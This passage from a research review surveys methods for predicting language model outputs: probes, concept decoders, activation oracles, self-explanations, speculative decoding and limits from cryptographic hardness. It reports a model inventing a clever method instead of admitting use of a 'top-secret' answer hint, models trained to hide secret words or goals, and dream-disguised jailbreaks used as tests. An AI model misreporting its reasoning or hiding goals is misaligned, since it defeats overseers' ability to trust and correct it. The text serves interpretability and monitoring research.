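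### Predicting the length of an answer

Length forecasts can help a company that serves many users schedule its chips better by identifying which requests will take long. *LEAP* (2026) points out that many systems make this forecast by running a separate text encoder over each prompt, although the language model has already processed the same prompt. A probe on the model's activations avoids this duplicate work.

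Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, asked how accurate such a forecast could possibly be. When software draws tokens at random, the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. They ran Qwen3-32B 200 times on each of 300 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For most prompts the lengths roughly followed a bell curve with some standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible guess is then the mean, and its average error is

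$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Averaged over the 300 prompts, this minimum error was 129.5 tokens. The best probe was off by 168.1 tokens, about 30 percent more. It came within 100 tokens of the actual length 49 percent of the time; a perfect predictor would do so 58 percent of the time. More elaborate probes did no better than a simple one that used the last token's activations from every layer.

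The minimum error grows with the length of the answer. For Qwen3-32B, $\sigma$ was about 0.149 times the mean length plus 27 tokens. For answers that average 2,000 tokens, $\sigma$ is therefore about 325 tokens and the smallest possible average error is about 260. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) models the lengths as heavy-tailed instead, which allows for more answers far longer than average. Shi and colleagues found one prompt with heavy-tailed answer lengths, but the lengths for most of the others were only slightly skewed.

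This limit comes from the random draws, not from how much computation a prediction takes. Fixing the random draws reduces the minimum error to zero. These experiments do not address how close to zero a predictor that uses little computation could then come.

### The question-difficulty confound

Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe that only recognises hard questions can predict wrong answers fairly well without detecting anything specific to the model being probed. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a predictor can do from the question alone. They used sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to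 Llama's activations, and sBERT is too small to contain much of the knowledge needed to answer the questions. It still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

A model may be good at science and bad at history, so a classifier can use the subject of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It can also use the format, since guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. The classifier can also pick up mistakes in grading. If the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the classifier learns to predict failure on questions of this type. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that rough automatic grading can make a probe appear to work when it does not.

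Activations did improve prediction in experiments by Seo and colleagues. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888, compared with 0.826 for the text encoder, sBERT. On Explain, which asks for longer answers, the probe scored 0.847 and sBERT 0.694. Seo and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. But a larger text encoder might recognise signs of difficulty that sBERT misses, so part of the difference may also be due to the questions.

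Stronger baselines narrow the gap. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that uses question embeddings from a large OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the text classifier scored about 0.05 higher than the probe for five of six language models. The probe scored higher only for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, by 0.826 to 0.759. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, which subtracts two averages, a cruder method than the text classifier's logistic regression. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the accuracy of correctness forecasts by at most 3 percentage points over the best features of the prompt, and reduced it by 2.5 points on obscure topics. Differences of this size were within the noise.

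A measure of the model's uncertainty can also predict about as well as a probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which families of physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. With 135 families, the uncertainty interval for this difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe may have had no advantage.

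*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply, because it separates difficulty for people from difficulty for a model. It used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions, with student performance records as the measure of human difficulty. Probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates less accurately (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, a probe trained on a model's successes predicted that model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did, so it was detecting more than what makes a problem hard for people.

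The probe also beat a baseline that used only the frequencies of words in the prompt. In predicting the success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's correlation was 0.64 and the baseline's was 0.47. On other mathematics problems, the AUROC for predicting whether Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would succeed was 0.84 with activations and 0.64 with word frequencies. However, word frequencies are a weaker baseline than the OpenAI embeddings. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length alone predicted success better (0.73) than a linear probe did (0.68).

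The confound matters less to an operator than to someone studying what information models contain about themselves, because a forecast that relies on the difficulty of the question can still be accurate. If a small text encoder forecasts equally well, the operator does not have to run the language model on the prompt. The finding makes the outcome look more predictable, even though it weakens the claim that activations are special.

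### What the model decides and what is true

The confound is less serious for predicting whether a model will refuse a question than for predicting whether its answer will be correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues that the model determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode the refusal at some point. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, and the model may contain no information about those facts.

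Other results fit this distinction between predicting a model's answer and predicting whether it is right. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one set of probes to predict which option a model would choose and another to predict which option was right. The probes for the model's choice were more accurate, often above 90 percent. Ashok and May could often predict the answer that a chain of thought would reach, but they did little better than chance at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong.

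Correctness is still partly predictable when a model tends to be uncertain about the questions it can't answer. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for a specific answer. The questions that got this reply had some of the lowest probe scores, lower than those of questions the models answered incorrectly. Among correct answers about birth years, the highest scores were for people as famous as Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The probe may therefore be measuring confidence, which predicts correctness except when the model is confidently wrong.

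### Transfer to other datasets

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA and tested it on five other datasets, because a probe that has learned patterns specific to one dataset should fail on another. They trained and tested the text classifier the same way, and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

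| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

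On the four sets between TriviaQA and GSM8K, the probe beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 cases. This is good evidence that the activations contain something more general than the subject of a trivia question. Fame could explain part of the probe's advantage. A model is more likely to know facts about famous people and large cities, and its activations may reflect fame, which is a property of the question, better than a general-purpose text embedding does.

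Transfer was less successful in other tests. When Seo and colleagues tested their ParaRel probe on subjects absent from its training data, its AUROC fell from 0.888 to 0.703. The text encoder's AUROC fell further, to 0.576. A much simpler predictor, the probabilities that Llama gave to its first answer token when told to reply in one word, outperformed the probe with an AUROC of 0.731. Ashok and May's multiple-choice and sentiment probes saved 81 percent of forward passes when trained only on other datasets, but the average loss of accuracy rose to 2.3 percentage points.

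### Mathematics

On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the trivia probe scored close to chance for most models, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and mathematical correctness differently.

This failure to transfer does not mean that success in mathematics is unpredictable. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, as did Lugoloobi and colleagues' mathematics probes. Dong and colleagues also found that a probe for the number of solution steps kept some of its accuracy when trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. None of these researchers has shown that a single probe works for both trivia and multi-step problems, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to code.

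A deeper problem may be that the model has not yet done the calculation when the probe reads its activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes a task in which a model reads a list of an ant's moves on a grid and then a proposed final position. The wrong positions were the endpoints of other paths, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was right. A probe for whether the position was right scored 0.70 on short paths. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, it scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. One would expect this drop if a single forward pass can carry out only a short chain of dependent steps.

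Longer reasoning also seems to make forecasts harder. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much it reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6 percent at the lowest setting to 92.0 percent at the highest, while the AUROC of a linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. These scores are averages over three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems. The model failed two of those at the highest setting, so that part of the average is very uncertain. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76.

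The results on the competition problems are more reliable because the test set has 2,975 of them. On these problems, the correlation between the linear probe's forecast and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and the nonlinear probe did much worse. The word-frequency baseline's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so part of the decline may come from the remaining failures, which could be more accidental and harder for any method to predict.

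### Choosing which model to run

Even an imperfect forecast can save computation if an operator has several models to choose from. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each model $i$ in a pool and sent each problem to the one with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the forecast probability of success on problem $x$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's average cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the 92 percent accuracy of the strongest option, GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting, for about 70 percent less money. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it matched the strongest option for $1.15 instead of $1.75.

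Some of these savings don't require predictions about individual problems. On GSM8K, the system selected Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 94.5 percent of the problems for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting solved 94.4 percent for $2.40. Comparing the two models' averages would have led to the same choice. The method also has to run every prompt through each model whose probe it uses. This adds little to the cost when answers are long, but it could use up much of the saving when prompts are long and answers are short.

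### One property at a time

A probe predicts only the property it was trained to predict. Forecasting refusal, length and correctness takes three probes and three sets of recorded outcomes, and none of these probes provides the text itself. *Future Lens* describes an attempt to recover the tokens themselves, but only a few tokens ahead. Other researchers train decoders that turn activations into descriptions.

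A probe at the end of the prompt also cannot distinguish between different answers to the same prompt. The activations there are identical on every run, so the probe makes the same forecast even if random sampling makes the model succeed on one run and fail on the next. At best, it can predict how often the model will succeed. If the model succeeds 70 percent of the time, the best yes-or-no forecast will be wrong on 30 percent of runs. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that on a logic task, the activations for the prompt predicted little beyond the difficulty of the question, while the activations for the first tokens of reasoning predicted more.

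## The view that summaries and smaller models can stand in for the network

A surrogate that could answer any question about a network's upcoming output would be more useful than a probe for a single property. Some researchers try to build one by translating the network's activations into a description and predicting the output from that. Others ignore the activations and use a second model to predict the network's output.

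### Predictive Concept Decoders

At Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an encoder that compresses activations to a short list of concepts and a decoder that answers questions from the list alone. The network they wanted to predict was Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, the encoder takes the 4,096 activations of one middle layer, scores them against 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 highest scores:

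$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row of weights for each concept, $b$ is a list of constants, and TopK sets all but the 16 largest scores to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the remaining scores back into 4,096 numbers. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of additional trained weights. It receives these numbers in place of the words of a prompt, followed by a question in ordinary text.

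The encoder has no access to the question, so it has to pick concepts that help with many questions rather than simply pass on the answer. To train the encoder and decoder, Huang and colleagues cut web pages into passages of 48 tokens. Llama read the first 32, the encoder compressed the activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. This requires no human labelling. They then trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

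The decoder was tested on the user's gender and age, which the training questions had left out. With only sixteen concepts per token, it was about as accurate as LatentQA, an earlier kind of decoder that reads all the activations directly, provided the first stage included enough web text.

Another test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. The decoder received the activations for the prompt but not for the response, and had to describe what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50 percent of the time. LatentQA did so less than 30 percent of the time, as did Llama when asked directly. With a different disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's score, so the 16 concepts had left out information that the activations contained.

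Huang and colleagues also gave Llama homework questions about large prime numbers, with a "top-secret" hint that contained the answer. When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its reply usually described an invented, clever method. The decoder's output mentioned the hint much more often, though again the decoder did best without the limit.

In both tests, the prompt already contained the information the decoder had to report. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the hint, and a careful reader can see through the dream. The text-only comparisons used Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model that the jailbreak had just fooled. A stronger model reading the same prompt might match the decoder. The results show that the decoder can report things Llama leaves out, but they don't show that it can forecast anything a good reader of the prompt could not.

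The list of concepts does make the decoder's answers easier to check. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what else Llama was considering during these comparisons, its answers included times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90 percent of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so the decoder's explanation is probably right. The evidence about refusals is weaker. The decoder's answers often gave legal liability as the reason for Llama's refusals, and a concept whose description mentions legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases, but that description also covers full stops and references to the future.

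A decoder of this size needs far more computation than a probe. If it reads the concepts for a 200-token prompt and then processes 50 tokens of question and answer, it uses about $4 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs, at two per parameter per token. This is an eighth of what Llama needs to generate 2,000 tokens, so the decoder saves computation when the response is long, but generating a 100-token response with Llama takes less computation than using the decoder.

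### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, dropped the list of concepts and trained language models to read activations directly and answer questions about them. The question begins with placeholder tokens, one for each list of activations $v$ that the oracle should read. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$ at the placeholder:

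$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added activations as large as those already there, whichever layer they came from. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training took 10 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model.

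The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. Another model followed hidden instructions in its prompts, and the oracle identified them 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. The best method that didn't use activations was to have the model continue a text that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three kinds of secret.

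Knowing that a model has a secret goal helps to predict its behaviour in general, but these tests did not cover predicting its next output. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B arithmetic problems to answer without any chain of thought, and asked the oracle which number the model was about to produce. The oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem was. They took the activations from halfway through the network, where the model may not yet have worked out the answer.

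In another experiment, Qwen3-32B had to choose between two answers to a moral question, and the user's stated preference could change its choice. Given the activations just before the response, the oracle predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Given activations from the whole response, it detected whether the user's preference had influenced the model with an AUROC of only 0.60. A probe reached 0.77 on this second task, but Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its own training data, so its score on new data would probably be lower.

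They also describe a problem they call text inversion, which affects every method of this kind. An oracle trained to predict nearby tokens can reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from the text. To test for this, they used word sequences that Qwen3-32B could produce both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact, so that the activations differed while the words stayed the same. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about missing information for both versions.

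Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded in *Building Better Activation Oracles* by changing the training data. They had another language model split chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. These questions train the oracle to forecast. Together with several other changes, they raised the score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles still hallucinate often, and further training on particular tasks did not make them better than linear probes.

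They also argue that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers scored the oracles. The original oracle tends to answer "no" to everything, so its accuracy on one test for flattery was 50 percent. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was right, and its AUROC was 0.83. The scoring method does not easily explain the results of Jakkli and colleagues on the moral questions, since they also measured AUROC.

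Asking repeatedly makes the oracles more reliable. On the secret-word task, the oracle's answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Of the kept answers, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases had enough agreement to be kept.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

A language model can also describe its own reasoning. If the description is accurate, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues define an explanation's precision as the share of such predictions that are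 correct.

On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77 percent and GPT-4's between 81 and 84 percent. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. An explanation's precision had almost no correlation with how convincing people found it. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

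Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict the answers without an explanation, and a reader who knows that penguins cannot fly might guess the model's answer anyway. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked readers to predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. They used the same set of questions, and most of the readers were language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker reader and by about 0.15 for a stronger one, which already predicted many answers without help. A chain of thought written before the answer helped no more than a justification written afterwards. Explanations also helped the human readers.

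The largest test so far is that of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model received a description of a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieve:

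$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction error that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 75 to 83 percent, they remove 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 32 percent. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11 to 37 percent, which corresponds to gains of 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy. It was 43 percent on questions about diabetes and 6 percent on moral dilemmas.

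Some explanations made predictions worse. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

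Even perfect explanations could not make every answer predictable, because some models answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have an NSG of 78 percent. The actual NSG was 36 percent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

These experiments measure how much information an explanation contains, and they don't save computation. Getting a model's yes-or-no answer takes one short run, while having a second large model read the case, the earlier answer and the explanation can take longer. An explanation could save work if one description let a reader predict thousands of answers. It would also help someone decide how far to trust a model before using it on new cases.

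The test is hard to extend to longer outputs, because a reader who correctly expects a summary to mention the people in a story won't guess its exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore treats the reader's prediction as a set of possible outputs. It breaks the prediction into single pieces of information and checks whether the model's output contains them.

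### Whether a model predicts itself best

Self-explanations might help because a model has information about itself that nobody else has, or because any sensible explanation would help. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They trained a model to answer questions about how it would behave in hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of its response to a given prompt would be. They also trained a different model on records of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well the two predicted that behaviour on new prompts.

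The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 3 70B was right about itself 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama 31.8 percent of the time. When Binder and colleagues trained a model further so that its behaviour changed, its predictions about itself tended to change too. But they found the advantage only for simple properties of short responses, not on more complex tasks. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for a similar advantage in models' knowledge of language, without giving the models special training. A model's answers about grammar matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

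Mayne and colleagues applied the same idea to explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better for all five model families, but the differences were small. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9 percent with self-explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other models. For Gemma 3, it was 35.0 percent and 33.2 percent. Explanations from other models therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. These explanations seem to be useful mostly because of general reasoning about the case, which different models share.

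Self-prediction also takes a full forward pass of the model, like an ordinary answer. It saves computation only if the model can predict a property of a long response without writing it out, and Binder and colleagues had little success with longer responses.

### Forecasts from follow-up questions and task demands

Many operators use a model through a company's servers and cannot see its activations. Dylan Sam, Marc Finzi and Zico Kolter (2025) showed that such an operator can still predict whether the model's answer is right. They asked the model a series of yes-or-no follow-up questions, such as whether it was confident in its answer, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They then trained a linear classifier to predict correctness from these probabilities instead of from activations.

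The classifier sometimes did better than probes on the activations of the same models. It could also detect when a hidden instruction had made a model answer wrongly, and distinguish between models of different sizes. One explanation is that the follow-up questions draw out the information about confidence that probes detect, in a form a classifier can learn from fewer examples. However, the method checks an answer the model has already given, so it cannot save the computation needed to produce it.

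Some forecasts use only the question, so they can be made before the model runs. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. GPT-4o assigns the ratings by following written instructions. A small predictor then learns, from a model's record on other questions, which combinations of demands the model can handle.

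This predictor did better than predictors trained on text embeddings and a language model trained to make the same forecasts. Its advantage was largest on kinds of task absent from the training data. Its success suggests that such ratings could be a stronger input-only baseline for probes than word frequencies or prompt length. But having GPT-4o rate a question on 18 scales may take more computation than running a small model on it.

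Other surrogates describe a whole family of networks rather than one. *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that specifies how closely the outputs at any two inputs should be related, to the outputs of many networks with the same design. For networks built from sine functions, the fitted process reproduced the repeating patterns, and it varied faster when the networks were deeper. For ReLU networks, it captured the general rise and fall but missed the sharp corner between them. Such a surrogate can help an engineer choose a design without training every candidate, but it gives only a rough idea of what any one network will output.

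### Speculative decoding

Many companies already use small models to predict the output of large ones, through a technique called speculative decoding that generates text faster. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google described it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). A small draft model writes the next few tokens, and the large model then processes them all in a single forward pass, which gives its probabilities at each position. The software accepts drafted tokens from left to right until it rejects one, then uses the large model's probabilities to choose a replacement.

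The rule for accepting draft tokens gives the output exactly the same probabilities as running the large model alone. If the draft model gives a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the software always accepts the token when $p$ is at least $q$, and otherwise accepts it with probability $p/q$. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives each 0.5. The software accepts every "dog" and five sixths of the "cats", so it outputs "cat" with probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5. It replaces the rejected "cats" with "dog", which raises the probability of "dog" to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. It accepts 90 percent of draft tokens.

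The acceptance rate $a$ therefore measures how well the small model predicts the large one. If each token passes independently with probability $a$ and the draft contains $g$ tokens, the expected number of tokens from each pass of the large model is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^g = \frac{1-a^{g+1}}{1-a}$$

The first 1 is the token the large model produces on every run, either to replace a rejected draft token or to follow a fully accepted draft. With $a = 0.8$ and $g = 4$, the sum is 3.36, so the large model runs less than a third as often as in ordinary generation.

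Speculative decoding is faster than ordinary decoding, but it does more arithmetic. Each check processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens on average, so the large model uses about 1.5 times as many FLOPs per token as usual, and the draft model adds more. The method is faster because a chip spends most of its time loading weights from memory and can process five tokens in nearly the same time as one. This reduces the number of sequential passes through the large model, but that model still has to check every token.

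### Acceptance rates and long texts

In the original experiments, the large model was a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, and the smallest draft model had 77 million. The draft model's acceptance rate was 75 percent for English-to-German translation with the most probable token chosen at every step, and 53 percent for summarising news articles with random draws. Even a table that predicted each token from only the previous one reached about 20 percent in translation. Many tokens are easy to predict because grammar or a set phrase leaves few alternatives.

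More recent systems often attach the drafting network to the large model so that it can use the large model's activations. The technical report for DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, gives an acceptance rate of 85 to 90 percent for one drafted token across various topics. By the formula, this yields 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, close to the 1.8-fold speedup DeepSeek measured.

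These acceptance rates apply to one token at a time. If each token is accepted independently with probability 0.8, the chance that 100 drafted tokens in a row pass is $0.8^{100}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. At 0.9 it is about 1 in 38,000. To have an even chance of passing 100 tokens, the draft model would need an acceptance rate of 99.3 percent, and for 2,000 tokens, 99.97 percent.

Real tokens are not independent, and some texts are much easier to predict than others. Suppose the acceptance rate is 99 percent for half of all texts and 61 percent for the other half. The average is still 80 percent, but the chance of passing 100 tokens in a row is about 18 percent, nearly all of it from the easy texts. A small model might therefore reproduce a standard legal notice in full but depart from the large model after a few words when writing a difficult proof.

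Acceptance rates may also overstate how well a draft model would do by itself. During speculative decoding, the large model corrects every rejected token, so the draft model always continues from text that the large model has accepted or corrected. Without these corrections, the draft model would continue from its own output, which could soon diverge from the large model's. It might still reach the same final answer in different words, but acceptance rates do not measure how often that happens.

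## Whether trained networks resemble systems without shortcuts

A small model cannot reproduce a long, difficult answer from a large one. This may be because nobody has built a good enough surrogate yet, or because large networks are like Rule 30 and there is no shortcut to find. Some networks are as hard to predict as the hardest computations, because a designer can choose weights that carry out those computations. It is less clear whether training produces such networks.

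### Networks that contain hard computations

A designer can turn any circuit of logic gates into a ReLU network of about the same depth. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$\text{AND}(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad \text{OR}(a,b)=a+b-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad \text{NOT}(a)=1-a$$

If a network implements a circuit, any shortcut for predicting the network's output also predicts the circuit's, so the network has no shortcut if the circuit has none. Most experts believe that some cryptographic circuits are hard to predict, though nobody has proved it.

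A pseudorandom function is one example of a system without shortcuts. It has a secret key of perhaps 128 random bits, and without the key, no efficient program can tell the function's outputs from coin flips, even if the program chooses the inputs. Suppose a designer builds a network that computes a single bit of the function's output, with the key stored in its weights. A surrogate trained on a million of the network's inputs and outputs would still have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 on new inputs, because a noticeably better surrogate could be used to tell the function's outputs from coin flips.

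This defeats surrogates that learn only from inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the weights may find the key in them, and a probe close to the output could succeed because the network has already done most of the computation by that point. But access to the weights does not always help, because cryptographic methods can obfuscate an AI model in the worst case, as Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Even without the weights, the network's average output is easy to predict. It must be very close to 1/2, because otherwise a program could distinguish the function from coin flips by sampling.

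The time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, is hard to shorten even for someone who can read every weight. The computation starts with a number $x$ and repeatedly squares it, keeping only the remainder after division by $N$, the product of two large secret primes $p$ and $q$. A looped network could do one squaring per loop. After $t$ loops the result is

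$$x^{2^t} \bmod N = x^{e} \bmod N, \qquad e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$$

for any $x$ that shares no factor with $N$. Take $N = 77$ and $t = 10$. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide $2^{10} = 1024$ by 6 × 10 = 60, which leaves 4. Ten squarings therefore have the same effect as raising $x$ to the fourth power, which takes only two. If $x$ is 2, the result is 16.

For an $N$ of 2,048 bits, this trick replaces a trillion squarings with a few thousand multiplications. But it requires the factors of $N$, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. Without them, the fastest known method is to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors barely help. So even a shortcut that takes no more space to write down than $N$ can be useless for predicting a network if nobody can find it.

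A user can ask a chatbot to solve a time-lock puzzle, even though nobody would train one for that purpose. If a language model could reliably do the required squarings in its chain of thought, a surrogate that quickly predicted its final answer for every such prompt would break the puzzle. A fast surrogate is therefore unlikely to predict a capable model's output correctly on every possible prompt.

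### Predicting one output and verifying all of them

People sometimes cite another hardness result as evidence that networks are unpredictable. Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the verification program *Reluplex* (2017), proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits, such as a dangerous command. Most theorists believe that no program can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

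Checking whether a given input is dangerous takes one forward pass, but finding a dangerous input is hard because each ReLU can be active or inactive. Fixing which ones are active reduces the network to a linear formula and makes the search easy, but 300 units have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, possible patterns. Reluplex can still verify some real networks. Katz and colleagues used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose networks were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

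A network can therefore be hard to verify even if each of its outputs takes very little computation. Conversely, it is easy to prove that the time-lock network never outputs a number larger than $N$, although predicting which number it will output seems to require all the squarings. NP-completeness is a good reason to doubt general guarantees about a network's behaviour, but it does not show that predicting the output for one prompt must take a lot of computation.

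### Coarse-graining

Even if a network's exact output can't be predicted by a shortcut, a rougher description of it may be. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether the same is possible for cellular automata. They tried to replace each of the 256 elementary rules with a coarser automaton that follows its own rule.

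Their procedure divides the row into blocks of $N$ cells. It runs the original rule for $N$ steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, which is enough to determine the middle block's new contents. It then looks for a function $P$ that gives each block a label, with fewer labels than there are possible blocks, and a coarse rule $g$ such that

$$P\big(f_N(x_1,x_2,x_3)\big) = g\big(P(x_1),P(x_2),P(x_3)\big)$$

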